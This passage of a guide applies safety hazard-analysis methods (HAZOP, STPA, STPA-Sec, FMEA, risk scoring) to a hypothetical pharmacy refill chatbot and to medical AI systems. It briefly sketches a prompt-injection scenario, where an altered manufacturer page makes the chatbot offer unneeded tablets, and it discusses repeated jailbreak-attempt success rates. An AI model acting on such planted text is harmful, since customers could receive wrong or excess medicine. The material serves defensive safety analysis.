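Aftab's next prototype was for patients with gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy. The chatbot asks for the patient's weight and trimester, then multiplies the weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester, to get a total daily dose of insulin. The arithmetic is simple to check, but the danger is that the chatbot may extract the wrong weight or trimester from the conversation.

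Aftab used HAZOP-UML for this analysis, a variant in which the analyst draws the conversation as a sequence of messages and applies guide words to each one. Applying "less" to the patient's weight produced a scenario in which the chatbot reads 70 as 7. With "as well as", the patient mentions that she is also tired, and the chatbot goes off topic and never finishes the calculation. With "no" applied to the chatbot's final message, the patient receives no dose.

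The guide word "other than" produced the worst case, in which the patient gives her weight as 154 pounds and the chatbot treats the number as kilograms. Under the formula, the correct dose in the third trimester is about 63 units, but the chatbot would tell her to take about 139. Getting the trimester wrong can raise the dose by at most 29%. Aftab rated the mix-up between pounds and kilograms as catastrophic and the other deviations in the published table as major.

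The deviations led to two hazards, a wrong dose and no dose. Getting no dose can harm a patient who needs insulin, just as a chatbot's refusal to answer can harm a user. A pharmacy customer can be harmed in a similar way if she can't find out whether her refill has gone through and stops taking her tablets to make them last.

Aftab argues that a less formal analysis might have missed the confusion over units. That is possible, but the thesis didn't compare the method with an ordinary discussion, where a midwife might have raised the problem early. A more modest argument for guide words is that they make a team consider every message, including the ones that look too simple to go wrong.

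### A telephone agent in NHS hospitals

The thesis's main case study is a voice agent that several NHS hospital trusts use after cataract surgery. Aftab gives it the pseudonym Hinata. It phones patients and asks about five symptoms: redness, severe pain, problems with vision, new floaters and flashing lights. It then decides whether the patient should return to hospital for a review. A human supervisor can check the call and enter the symptoms independently.

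Aftab analysed Hinata with SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of HAZOP for software. The analyst follows information from one part of the system to another, working backwards from the final output. SHARD uses five guide words. "Omission" means that the information never arrives, "commission" that it arrives when it isn't needed, "early" and "late" that it arrives at the wrong time, and "value" that its content is wrong. One person can do a SHARD analysis, whereas a HAZOP usually needs a team.

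These are some of the published rows, in simpler wording.

| Information | Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the patient meant** | Value | Hinata picks the wrong meaning | Too few training examples, or wrong ones | A wrong automated decision |
| **A symptom** | Omission | The record is blank | A misunderstanding or a faulty form | An incomplete automated decision |
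| **The conversation** | Late | It reaches the next stage after a delay | A slow network or a fault in the interface | A delayed referral |
| **The supervisor's entry** | Early | The supervisor enters symptoms too soon | Human error | A wrong decision |

The supervisor's row is the most relevant to the pharmacy. The supervisor's entry takes priority over Hinata's own assessment, so a hurried supervisor can replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Aftab recommends keeping the entry fields locked until Hinata reads its summary back to the patient. The pharmacy could similarly keep its "approve" button locked until the customer's current prescription is on the pharmacist's screen. The original taxonomy had no place for people who review a chatbot's work, and Aftab added one because of this case.

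Aftab drew up a log of four hazards from these rows. Hinata might refer too few patients, refer too many, refer somebody too late, or confuse one patient with another. In workshops, the developers and clinicians rated all four as unlikely. They rated over-referral as minor, since it mostly causes anxiety and wastes appointments. They rated the other three as major, because a patient can lose much of her sight if a complication such as a detached retina is missed.

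Aftab then interviewed one technical and two clinical stakeholders, who agreed that the hazards were realistic. The medical director wanted to add that the right people should get to the right place. The agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that the log is complete, because the three had the finished log in front of them, they already knew the system or its clinical pathway, and no patient took part. Asking the stakeholders to list hazards themselves before they saw the log would have been more informative.

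None of the published SHARD tables lists a deliberate cause. The log includes confusion between patients, but the tables omit the case of a relative who answers the telephone and pretends to be the patient. This omission may be reasonable for a call about sore eyes, since an impostor would have little to gain. The pharmacy can't make the same assumption, because it hands out medicines that people steal and resell.

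### What carries over to a language model

In most current chatbots, a single language model interprets the message, decides what to do and writes the reply. Engineers have no separate label to inspect between interpreting and deciding, and it is unclear where rows about those stages would fit in the analysis. Aftab says that the taxonomy and the analysis may be partly relevant to such systems, but that the thesis does not establish this.

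Analysts can still examine the information going into and out of the model. The pharmacy's model receives the customer's words, the chain's standing instructions, text from web pages and results from the tools. It produces replies and requests to the tools. Aftab suggests future work applying SHARD or HAZOP to similar flows in systems that look things up in outside documents.

A refill request suits this approach well because it has only a few fields, and each is either right or wrong. The guide word "value" leads the analyst to consider a request for the wrong strength, "commission" a request the chatbot sends when the customer only asked the price, and "late" a request that waits over a long weekend while the customer runs out of tablets. The analyst can see that any of these could hurt somebody without knowing how the model reached its decision.

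Replies are much harder to examine. Applying "value" to a reply gives "the answer is wrong", which puts thousands of different failures in one row. The team can split that row by intended use, with separate rows for how to take a medicine, its side effects and its interactions with other medicines. It also needs to add failure modes that Aftab left for later work, notably invented medical facts and prompt injection.

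### Objections and replies

HAZOP depends on a clear intention, and the intention the team chooses affects what it finds. Suppose the pharmacy writes "the chatbot places the refill that the customer requests". The man who resells his sleeping tablets causes no deviation, because he asks for a refill and gets it. If the intention is instead "the chain supplies medicines for the customer's own treatment", the guide word "other than" leads the team to his reselling. The team should therefore write an intention for the whole service as well as for each tool.

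This is less useful for open-ended products. *ARGOS* gives "navigate" and "lift" as typical entries in a robot's list of functions, and a team can easily imagine too much or too little lifting. But the team would struggle to say what the guide word "part of" means for an assistant meant to help with any lawful task.

One possible answer is to measure deviations against what the user expects. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) proposes X-HAZOP, a family of methods that includes one for ethical hazards. The team applies guide words such as "more", "less", "never" and "opposite" to a system's functions and characteristics, such as how much it does without being asked. A hazard may exist wherever the system's behaviour differs from the user's expectations. At the pharmacy, a customer might ask about cough syrup and receive a warning that mentions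 her antidepressants while a colleague is looking at her screen. The warning may be correct and the tool may have worked perfectly, but the chatbot used more of her history than she expected.

The evidence for the ethical version is thin. Menon and Rainer report one workshop, in which five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis examined an assistive robot. The guide word "more" led them to hazards including loss of privacy and addiction to the robot, and "opposite" led to deception and loss of trust. They ran out of time before covering every combination, but found two hazards that Menon and Rainer say are missing from the usual lists, including erosion of the user's confidence. Participants thought they would have missed some hazards without the guide words, but no second group worked without them for comparison. They found the discussion after the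 guide words most useful, which suggests that a team shouldn't rush to fill in every cell.

Another objection is that engineers designed these methods for accidents. A column for deliberate causes partly answers this, but it doesn't account for a thief who studies the pharmacy's safeguards. If the chain emails customers about logins from new devices, a thief who also controls the customer's email can delete the message before she sees it. For every deliberate cause, the team should also work out whether the person behind it could see the existing control and get round it.

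Combinations are harder to deal with because both methods examine one deviation at a time. Aftab notes that a speech recognizer may cope with an accent in a quiet room and with a native speaker in a noisy one, but fail when someone with an accent speaks in a noisy room. A team can discuss the ten pairs in a five-row table in an afternoon, but a hundred-row table has 4,950 pairs. Even checking every pair would not capture the warfarin accident, which required four things to go wrong together. A practical shortcut is to group the rows that rely on the same control and consider what happens to all of them when that control fails. In the pharmacy example, the team would start with the rows that rely on the pharmacist.

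Grouping won't reveal problems that arise from how components interact when each is working as intended. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers failures that emerge when several AI agents work together. The pharmacy could have a simple case with just one outside agent, the AI assistant that orders refills on a timer. The chatbot passes on what looks like a valid request, and the pharmacist approves it because the prescription is current. Tablets pile up in the customer's bathroom cabinet, although none of the components in the table has failed.

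## Examining how the system is controlled with STPA

The tablets pile up in the customer's bathroom cabinet because nobody has both the information and the authority to stop this. STPA suits problems like this. The team works out who or what gives commands in the system, what information they have when they give them, and when a command would be dangerous.

Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps. The team defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how those actions and hazards could come about. Later steps often expose gaps in earlier ones, so the team should expect to return to them.

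### Losses and hazards

The pharmacy analysis needs only three losses: death or injury (L-1), exposure of a customer's private medical information (L-2), and financial loss to a customer, the chain or an outsider (L-3). The team counts the pharmacist as part of the system, so the hazards concern the medicines the chain supplies as well as the chatbot's requests.

| | Hazard | Could lead to |
|---|---|---|
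| **H-1** | The chain supplies a medicine or strength that the customer's doctor has stopped or replaced | L-1 |
| **H-2** | The chain supplies more of a medicine than the customer's treatment requires | L-1, L-3 |
| **H-3** | The chain does not supply a current medicine before the customer runs out | L-1 |
| **H-4** | The chain hands a medicine to someone who is neither the patient nor acting for her | L-1, L-3 |
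| **H-5** | The chain discloses a customer's medicines to someone with no right to know about them | L-2 |

Leveson and Thomas advise against listing more than about seven to ten hazards, because a long list is hard to review and people overlook what is missing. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard. "The chatbot makes an unsafe request", for example, gives the team nothing to check. If the team later finds a dangerous command that leads to none of the listed hazards, it has probably left out a hazard.

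Inverting H-1 gives the constraint that the chain must supply only what the doctor currently prescribes. A second constraint can cover failures of the first. If the chain has supplied the wrong strength, it must find out and reach the customer before she takes it. Teams that think only about prevention tend to forget this second kind of constraint.

### The control structure

A *controller* is a person, organization or piece of software that gives commands, which STPA calls control actions. It receives feedback about the situation and the effects of its commands, and it bases its decisions on a *process model*, its working picture of the situation. The usual diagram shows the controllers with the most authority at the top, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up.

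The table below gives the same information for the pharmacy, with an extra column for gaps.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribing doctor** | Starts, changes or stops a medicine | What the patient says at appointments | Which old prescriptions still have refills; what the patient has ordered |
| **Pharmacist** | Approves or rejects a refill request | The request; the customer's prescriptions, if he opens them | What the customer said to the chatbot; how many tablets she has left |
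| **Customer** | Asks for a refill or cancels one | The chatbot's reply; the label on the packet | Whether her doctor's latest change has reached the pharmacy |
| **Chatbot** | Places a refill request | The order history; a message that the request has arrived | The current prescription; how many tablets the customer has left |
| **The chain's product team** | Sets the standing instructions and the tools' permissions | Conversation logs; complaints | Harm that nobody reports |
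| **Model supplier** | Updates the model | Its own tests; reports from business customers | How an update affects refill requests |

Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the structure can make some flaws obvious. A controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose a safe command, or two controllers may give conflicting commands without either noticing. The pharmacy has both problems. The chatbot requests medicines without seeing the current prescription, and a customer can ask for a medicine that her doctor has just stopped. The structure shows that somebody can give a command, but it doesn't show whether the command will be obeyed.

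It can be unclear who controls whom. The chatbot's request makes the pharmacist respond, but he can reject it, and Leveson and Thomas distinguish triggering a response from having control. A pilot who declares an emergency gets a response from air traffic control but has no authority over it. The team can therefore treat the refill order as what is being controlled, since the chatbot creates it and the pharmacist decides what happens to it.

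Rismani and colleagues met the same difficulty with their sepsis alert. The alert is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but the system constrains their decisions if the hospital requires them to act on it. The pharmacy chain could unintentionally make a similar change by telling its pharmacists to approve anything the chatbot had marked as routine. The chatbot would then in effect be approving its own requests. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing a command with feedback in the diagram usually does little damage, because the same problem turns up later when the team looks for causes.

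### Unsafe control actions

The team now considers four ways each control action could lead to a hazard: it could be missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. A single refill request has no duration, but suppose the chain is considering an automatic refill, which the chatbot would start when a customer asked and keep running every month.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
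| **Missing** | The chatbot does not place a refill request when a customer with two days' supply left has asked for a current medicine | H-3 |
| **Wrong** | The chatbot places a refill request for a strength that the customer's doctor has replaced | H-1 |
| **Mistimed** | The chatbot places a refill request while the customer still has most of her last supply | H-2 |
| **Wrong duration** | The chatbot keeps an automatic refill running after the doctor has stopped the medicine | H-1 |

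Engineers might build the automatic refill as two commands, one to start it and one to stop it. Neither would have a duration, so the team would find the danger in the last row as a missing or late stop command instead.

Each entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context takes the most thought, because a command that was dangerous in every context should not be in the product. It should describe the actual situation and leave out what the controller takes to be true. If the team wrote "when the chatbot mistakes the last order for the current prescription", it would build one cause into the entry and could miss others, such as a customer who knows her dose has changed but asks for the old strength because she thinks the new one is too weak.

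Commands that include an amount need extra attention. A request can be for the right medicine at the right time but for three months' supply instead of one.

Leveson and Thomas say the four types provably cover every way a command can go wrong, but people still have to think of the contexts in which that could happen.

The team cannot drop a row just because the pharmacist would probably catch the mistake. STPA assumes the worst case, and nobody would deliberately build a chatbot that sends wrong requests and rely on someone to catch them. The doctor and the pharmacist get their own rows too, so the warfarin accident needs three, one for each of them and one for the chatbot.

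### Tracing one action to its causes

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command. It may break down, its decision rule may be flawed, another controller may give it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. For the early refill request, each reason has both innocent and hostile versions.

| Reason | Innocent cause | Hostile cause |
|---|---|---|
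| **The chatbot's software breaks down** | It restarts after a crash and sends the last request again | Somebody crashes it on purpose to make it repeat a request |
| **Its decision rule is flawed** | Nobody told it to check when the last supply should run out | An employee deletes that check to help a friend who sells tablets |
| **Another controller gives it an unsafe command** | The customer's AI assistant asks for a refill whenever a reminder fires | A thief with her password asks for an extra supply |
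| **Its process model is wrong** | The order history updates overnight, so today's order isn't in it yet | An outsider adds a false notice to a manufacturer's web page saying that recent deliveries need replacing |

Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake at this stage is to list single causal factors, such as "order history delayed", without explaining how they combine. A full scenario might begin with a customer who orders her tablets in the morning and by the evening can't remember whether she did. She asks the chatbot, which finds no recent order because the order history is delayed, and places a second one. Two pharmacists each approve one of the orders, and she goes home with twice her usual supply.

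In the hostile scenario, a customer asks about side effects, and the chain's software fetches the altered web page. The chatbot repeats the false notice and offers to replace her tablets. She accepts, since the offer comes from her own pharmacy, and the pharmacist approves the request because her prescription is current.

The refill tool could stop both by comparing each request with the date and size of the last order, using a record that updates immediately, and refusing any request that comes too early. Because the rule is in the tool, text on a web page can't change it. The rule would also stop the AI assistant and the thief's extra order. But it would also refuse a customer who has dropped her tablets in the sink, which is H-3, so a pharmacist must be able to override it.

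The man who resells his sleeping tablets would pass this check because he always waits until the first permitted day. H-2 still applies to him, and he is hard to stop because none of the controllers in the control structure finds out whether he takes the tablets. No change to the chatbot would reveal this, although his doctor could ask him at the next appointment.

Hazards can also arise when every command is correct but something goes wrong afterwards. The chatbot might place a request on time, but the queue could lose it after sending the confirmation, leaving the customer waiting for a delivery that isn't coming. A former partner who knows her password could cause the same result by cancelling the order.

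### STPA-Sec and what it leaves out

Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to deliberate causes, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. They argue that security and safety specialists share the task of preventing losses. They want security analysts to examine the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state, which the threat then exploits, because analysts often treat the threat itself as the cause of a loss. Young and Leveson intend a mixed team of security, operations and subject experts to do the analysis.

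Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, explain that STPA-Sec follows the same procedure as STPA, except that the analyst identifies vulnerabilities instead of hazards. Leveson and Thomas put the security questions in the last step. The team considers whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read each command and each piece of feedback, and whether one could have introduced a flaw in a decision rule.

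With this approach, the team doesn't need to know who its attackers are. The rule against early refills blocks an early request whether it comes from a thief, a bored teenager or a badly programmed assistant. Yu et al. compare this to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. But the rule doesn't stop a thief who learns it and orders on the first permitted day, before the real customer does.

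Leaving deliberate causes until the end is also risky because a team that is running out of time will be tempted to skip them. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019) describes the security analysis as coming after the safety analysis, when the team looks for causal factors. Filling in the innocent and hostile columns together, row by row, avoids this risk.

In *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016), Schmittner, Ma and Puschner applied STPA-Sec to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. According to Yu et al., they found that the method lacked guidance on deliberate scenarios, left out data exchanges not directly connected to control, and did not properly cover confidentiality.

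Yu et al. use software updates for cars to illustrate the confidentiality problem. An analyst using STPA-Sec would consider whether the car might accept an illegal request or drop a valid response. Someone who secretly copies the data in transit causes neither error, so the analyst may overlook this threat.

The pharmacy has a similar gap. When a customer asks about an HIV medicine, the chain's software fetches the manufacturer's page for that medicine. If the request also includes identifying information, such as her account number, the manufacturer could learn that she may have HIV. H-5 covers this, but checking for the four types of unsafe control action doesn't reveal it, because every command is correct.

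Yu et al. propose replacing the control structure with a diagram of how data moves. They tried both versions on a system that lets a phone or similar device act as a car key, and concluded that theirs identified information problems more directly. The pharmacy chain could keep its control structure and draw a second diagram that traces customers' questions and order histories to every place that stores or receives them. The team would then ask who can read the data in each place.

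STPA-Sec also doesn't supply knowledge of attacks. It leads the team to ask whether somebody could fake the text on a manufacturer's page, but the team has to learn how prompt injection works and how often it succeeds from other sources, such as competition results and people who have tested chatbots.

### A chatbot that recommends trails

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies STPA to a chatbot that recommends walking trails, whereas most published uses of the method concern aircraft, cars and other machines that can kill people. The chatbot was inspired by an existing assistant inside ChatGPT that looks up trails on the AllTrails website and whose developers had added few safeguards of their own.

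Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suggest entries at each step, and people reviewed the suggestions. The team identified 20 stakeholders, including indirect ones such as local businesses and the organizations that manage trails. They derived 145 losses from what these stakeholders valued. The model then generated 1,159 hazards, about eight for each loss, in a few minutes and for less than $2. It merged these into 50, with people deciding how finely to divide them.

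The paper prints four of the 50 and lists the rest in a supplementary spreadsheet. None of the four concerns deliberate misuse, and the paper gives no count of those that do. One is that the chatbot recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. The others are poor personalization, no central monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent or see their data.

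Loss scenarios are a better place to look for misuse than the hazard list, because deliberate causes belong there. Both loss scenarios printed in the paper have unintentional causes, with data scientists who trust a new version of the model too much or have too much data to deal with. Anyone using this approach for a product that people might attack should therefore explicitly ask the model for hostile scenarios.

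The 50 hazards also vary in quality. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution, but Leveson and Thomas say a hazard should describe a dangerous state and leave the solution open. Producing such entries with a language model takes little effort, but people still have to notice and rewrite them.

Hong and colleagues then designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards, with the model suggesting 10 to 15 ideas for each. When they analysed the result, they found a weakness in their monitoring plan. It included a dashboard, but nothing ensured that the operator would look at it, notice problems or keep looking after too many false alarms. They added automated alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a person to check in with the operator every month. This analysis is probably the most convincing part of the study, because it found a problem in how people would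 use the safeguard rather than in the software.

The example is an illustration by researchers who favour the method. They did not test whether ordinary developers could do the same analysis, and they warn that developers without safety training might produce a shallower one or rely too much on the model. They also say that the work can quickly become unmanageable.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that helps with hazard analysis, treating the language model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If the pharmacy chain gave a model a supplier's documents and asked it to identify hazards, someone who had altered those documents could influence which hazards it listed.

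### PHASE

Rismani and colleagues used their experience with STPA to write a guideline for people with no training in system safety, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Besides the sepsis alert, they analysed software that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each case, some covering the product in use and others covering earlier work such as collecting data and developing the model.

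They adapted STPA by extending the losses beyond injury to include poor performance and social harms, such as a loss of creativity or diversity among artists, and they recommend using published taxonomies to find more losses. They also sorted unsafe control actions into three groups: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication between teams.

The category for misuse also includes mistakes by professionals. In one example, the people preparing data for the sepsis alert choose variables that already reflect doctors' suspicions of sepsis. The model is supposed to alert doctors before they suspect anything, so this would defeat its purpose. In another, developers of an image generator set a filter's threshold badly and let harmful images through. An attacker might exploit the badly set filter, but a team using PHASE would still need to consider that separately.

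Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE. It examines the whole system, takes social causes and harms into account, connects each harm to the people who could prevent it, and helps the team monitor new hazards as the system changes. The third benefit would be particularly useful to the pharmacy chain. If a model update makes the chatbot more likely to place orders, the control structure shows that the supplier made the change and that the chain's product team has to detect its effects.

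These claims rest on the researchers' reflections on their own three analyses. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline, but nobody compared its results with those of another method. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's values affect the outcome and that the work takes time and expertise. They add that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves little room for shared decisions or social influence. For example, a son who persuades his father to take fewer tablets isn't commanding him in any ordinary sense.

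None of the three cases involved an AI agent that uses tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) draws on STPA for such agents, using one that manages a calendar as an example.

### Comparison with FMEA and HAZOP

Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front of him in a planned test. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software chose a live missile that was in a better position. The pilot followed his orders and the software did what its designers intended. An FMEA table would have no obvious row for this, because no component failed. With STPA, the team would ask when it is dangerous to fire a live missile, and then whether the pilot knew which missile the software would choose.

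A less serious case shows how a security measure can itself cause the problem. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the boat's movement triggered the device. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

The pharmacy chain could make the same kind of mistake by locking accounts after a login from a new device. This would stop some thieves, but it would also lock out a customer who had lost her phone and needed her heart tablets. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) likewise describes STPA as a response to unsafe interactions between components that are working correctly.

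HAZOP can find some of these problems if the team states its intentions broadly enough, as with the man who sells his tablets. STPA adds a record of who could have intervened and what they would have needed to know. In the example of the pile of tablets, neither the chatbot nor the pharmacist has a record of how many the customer has left, so the team can see which information to provide and to whom.

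People disagree about how much time and money STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas say that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found everything the older methods did and more, for much less time and money. They have a stake in the method, so their claim needs independent support. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents cost as the main obstacle to wider use, and Hong and colleagues call STPA labour-intensive. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) viewed STPA favourably and thought the agency could review safety analyses based on it, though their project did not cover cybersecurity.

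The pharmacy's control structure has only six controllers and 11 control actions, but checking each action against STPA's four types of unsafe control action gives 44 combinations. Even if a third of them don't apply, analysts will have to identify several contexts and causes for most of the rest. A small team might need a week or two for this, compared with perhaps a day or two for an FMEA of two tools.

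*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that finding unsafe control actions relies heavily on the analyst's expertise. For example, a software engineer probably wouldn't think to include the week after hospital discharge as a context for every refill request, but a pharmacist would, knowing that people often come home with new tablets when they still have plenty of old ones.

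STPA handles the chatbot's answers no better than HAZOP does, because one entry for wrong answers would again cover thousands of them. The fraudster's text message is even harder to identify, because it involves no refill order and none of the 11 control actions. Rismani and colleagues treat artists' prompts as control actions, and the chain could do the same by adding "a user asks the chatbot to write a message". The team would then have to think of someone asking for a message in the chain's name, which is easier if the fraudster is already on its list of misuses.

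A chain that can't afford a full analysis could apply STPA to refill requests alone and use its misuse list and HAZOP for the chatbot's answers. It should include the planned automatic refill, since Leveson and Thomas recommend starting before the design is settled, when changes are cheap. The analysis has already shown that the chatbot could not detect that a doctor had stopped a medicine. The chain can fix this before it builds the feature, or decide not to build it.

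## Rating the likelihood and severity of misuse

The pharmacy chain now has a list of misuses, rows of component failures and dozens of unsafe control actions. It can't deal with everything before release, so it has to prioritize. Most teams do this by rating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. For misuse, likelihood is usually harder to estimate than severity because it depends on what people decide to do.

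### Scores made from ranks

In a five-by-five risk matrix, the team rates each harm from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, then multiplies the two ratings.

| | Rare (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Death (5)** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| **Lasting injury (4)** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| **Harm needing treatment (3)** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
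| **Minor harm (2)** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **Nuisance (1)** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A team might treat scores of 15 or more as urgent and scores below 5 as minor. The method is quick, and its greatest benefit may be that two people who rate the same harm differently have to explain why.

The scores are less trustworthy than they look. A rare death and an almost certain nuisance both score 5. If "possible" covers anything from once a year to once a month, two harms in the same cell can differ twelvefold in frequency. The likelihood labels also need a unit. Something that happens in one conversation in 100,000 sounds rare, but it will happen about 20 times a month on a chatbot with two million monthly conversations. Aftab's workshops rated all four hazards of the hospital telephone agent "unlikely", a rating nobody can check unless it comes with a number and a time period.

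FMEA teams often multiply ranks for severity, occurrence and detection to get a *risk priority number*. Each rank runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection rank means that existing controls would probably miss the failure.

Suppose a thief could use a stolen password to order enough of a strong painkiller to kill somebody. The team gives this a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2, and a detection rank of 2 because the pharmacist would probably notice. Multiplying the three gives a score of 40. Wrong answers about refunds get a severity of 4, an occurrence of 4, and a detection rank of 3, for a score of 48. A team that worked down the list by score would fix the refund answers first, even though the painkiller order is far more severe.

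Multiplying ranks is misleading because they give only an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. If the scale's designers had labelled the worst severity 13 instead of 10, the painkiller would score 52 and rank highest, even though neither harm had changed.

Suppose the thief's order happens once a year and the pharmacist misses it 5% of the time, while refund errors happen 50 times a year and staff miss 10% of them. The chain would then expect five uncorrected refund errors every year and one dangerous order to get through every 20 years, but few people would give the refund errors priority.

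The chain can avoid the worst of this by reviewing every harm that could kill or permanently injure someone, whatever its score, and using the scores only to sort harms of similar severity. It should also question low detection ranks for deliberate misuse, because a thief can work out that a pharmacist who would notice an order for 300 tablets may not notice ten orders for 30.

### Why failure rates don't apply to opponents

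Suppose the refill tool has a fault that makes it skip the quantity check for one medicine in a thousand. If customers' requests were spread evenly across medicines, customers would meet the fault by chance in about 0.1% of them. A thief who has discovered the fault can deliberately order that medicine every time, so he would meet it in close to 100% of his requests.

Attackers also keep trying, and they share the methods that work, which people with no skill can then copy. One successful attack in testing may therefore mean thousands after release.

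Safeguards change what attackers do, too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that most current risk models describe one likely attack against fixed defences, although attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. If the chain starts checking new devices at login, some thieves will give up and others will steal phones, so the chain can't just subtract the attacks it has blocked from last year's total.

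### Two calculations

All the numbers in these two calculations are invented. In the first, the chatbot has 2,000,000 conversations a month, 0.05% of them are hostile, and 2% of the hostile ones succeed:

2,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.02 = 20 successes a month

A 2% success rate produces 20 successes a month, or 240 a year, which is more serious than the 2% may look in a test report. The result also depends heavily on the hostile share, which no test of the chatbot can measure. If that share could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.2%, and the success rate anywhere from 1% to 10%, there could be between 2 and 400 successes a month. A team that reported only "20" would leave out most of this uncertainty.

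The calculation counts conversations, and the 1,000 hostile ones might come from 1,000 people who each tried once or from five people who each tried 200 times. The second calculation is about one of those five. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

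1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, but real attempts seldom are. The table starts from the same invented 1% and changes the assumption of independence.

| What happens | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 200 independent tries at 1% | 87% |
| The same request 200 times to a chatbot that always gives the same answer | 1% |
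| Half of all targets can't be beaten, and each try on the others has a 2% chance | 49% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance rises to 3% after 100 tries | 98% |
| The chain blocks the account after 20 tries | 18% |
| Ten people each make 20 tries before the chain blocks them | 87% |

In the second row, the 1% is the chance that the attacker happened to pick a request that works, and repeating that request doesn't raise it. The third row has the same average success rate per try as the first, but the attacker may be facing a target he can't beat. Something like this probably explains why attackers given 100 attempts at Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 63% of the time in the Gray Swan benchmark. If the attempts had been independent, the single-attack success rate of 4.7% would have given about 99%.

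The last two rows show that a limit on attempts works against one person with one account but does little against a group that shares notes.

The chance of at least one success can also be the wrong measure when a method can be reused. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that an attacker who has found one way to move through a network may reuse it, which makes later successes more likely. The same applies to a chatbot. If each of 200 independent tries has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is two, but an attacker who finds reliable wording on the 70th try could succeed with most of the remaining 130. For reusable methods, the chain should include an estimate of how long it would take to notice and stop them.

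### NIST's approach and marginal risk

In the second draft of its guide to misuse, released in January 2025, NIST asks developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of harm for each threat profile, with numbers where possible. A threat profile is similar to the misuse case in the pharmacy's list. The estimate should account for how many people might want to do the harm, what they are willing and able to do, and what already stands in their way, such as the difficulty of getting physical materials.

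A developer can start before its model exists by looking at what people have done with similar models already in use. It then tests whether its own model has the abilities that each profile needs. NIST suggests beginning with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to slower, more realistic tests if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should try to get the best performance they can from the model and allow for any extra time or money a real attacker would have.

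NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists greater emphasis on *marginal risk* among its changes from the first draft. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If fraudsters would steal card details from 100 of a pharmacy's customers a year without its chatbot and from 110 with it, the marginal harm is the theft of ten more customers' details a year.

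Measuring what a chatbot adds to a baseline stops a developer from blaming its product for every crime in which somebody used it, but the result depends on the baseline. The pharmacy's order page already shows a thief most of what the chatbot would tell him, so the chatbot seems to add little. But the pharmacy chain also runs the order page, and it shouldn't use one of its own weaknesses to excuse another. A better baseline would be the tools a thief would still have if the chain fixed both.

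A baseline can also drift if each new model is compared only with the one before. If every model adds 5% to the harm that was possible with its predecessor, each release looks minor, yet after 15 releases the harm has doubled. Baselines may also become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI becomes a routine part of attacks, data on attacks made without it will be harder to find, and researchers may have to recruit volunteers and compare their work with and without AI.

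NIST also suggests leaving a *margin of safety*, an allowance for the difference between the risk the developer estimated before release and the actual risk afterward. The two can differ because, for instance, people will keep learning how to misuse the model. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain, so for the pharmacy, a wide range is itself a reason for stronger safeguards.

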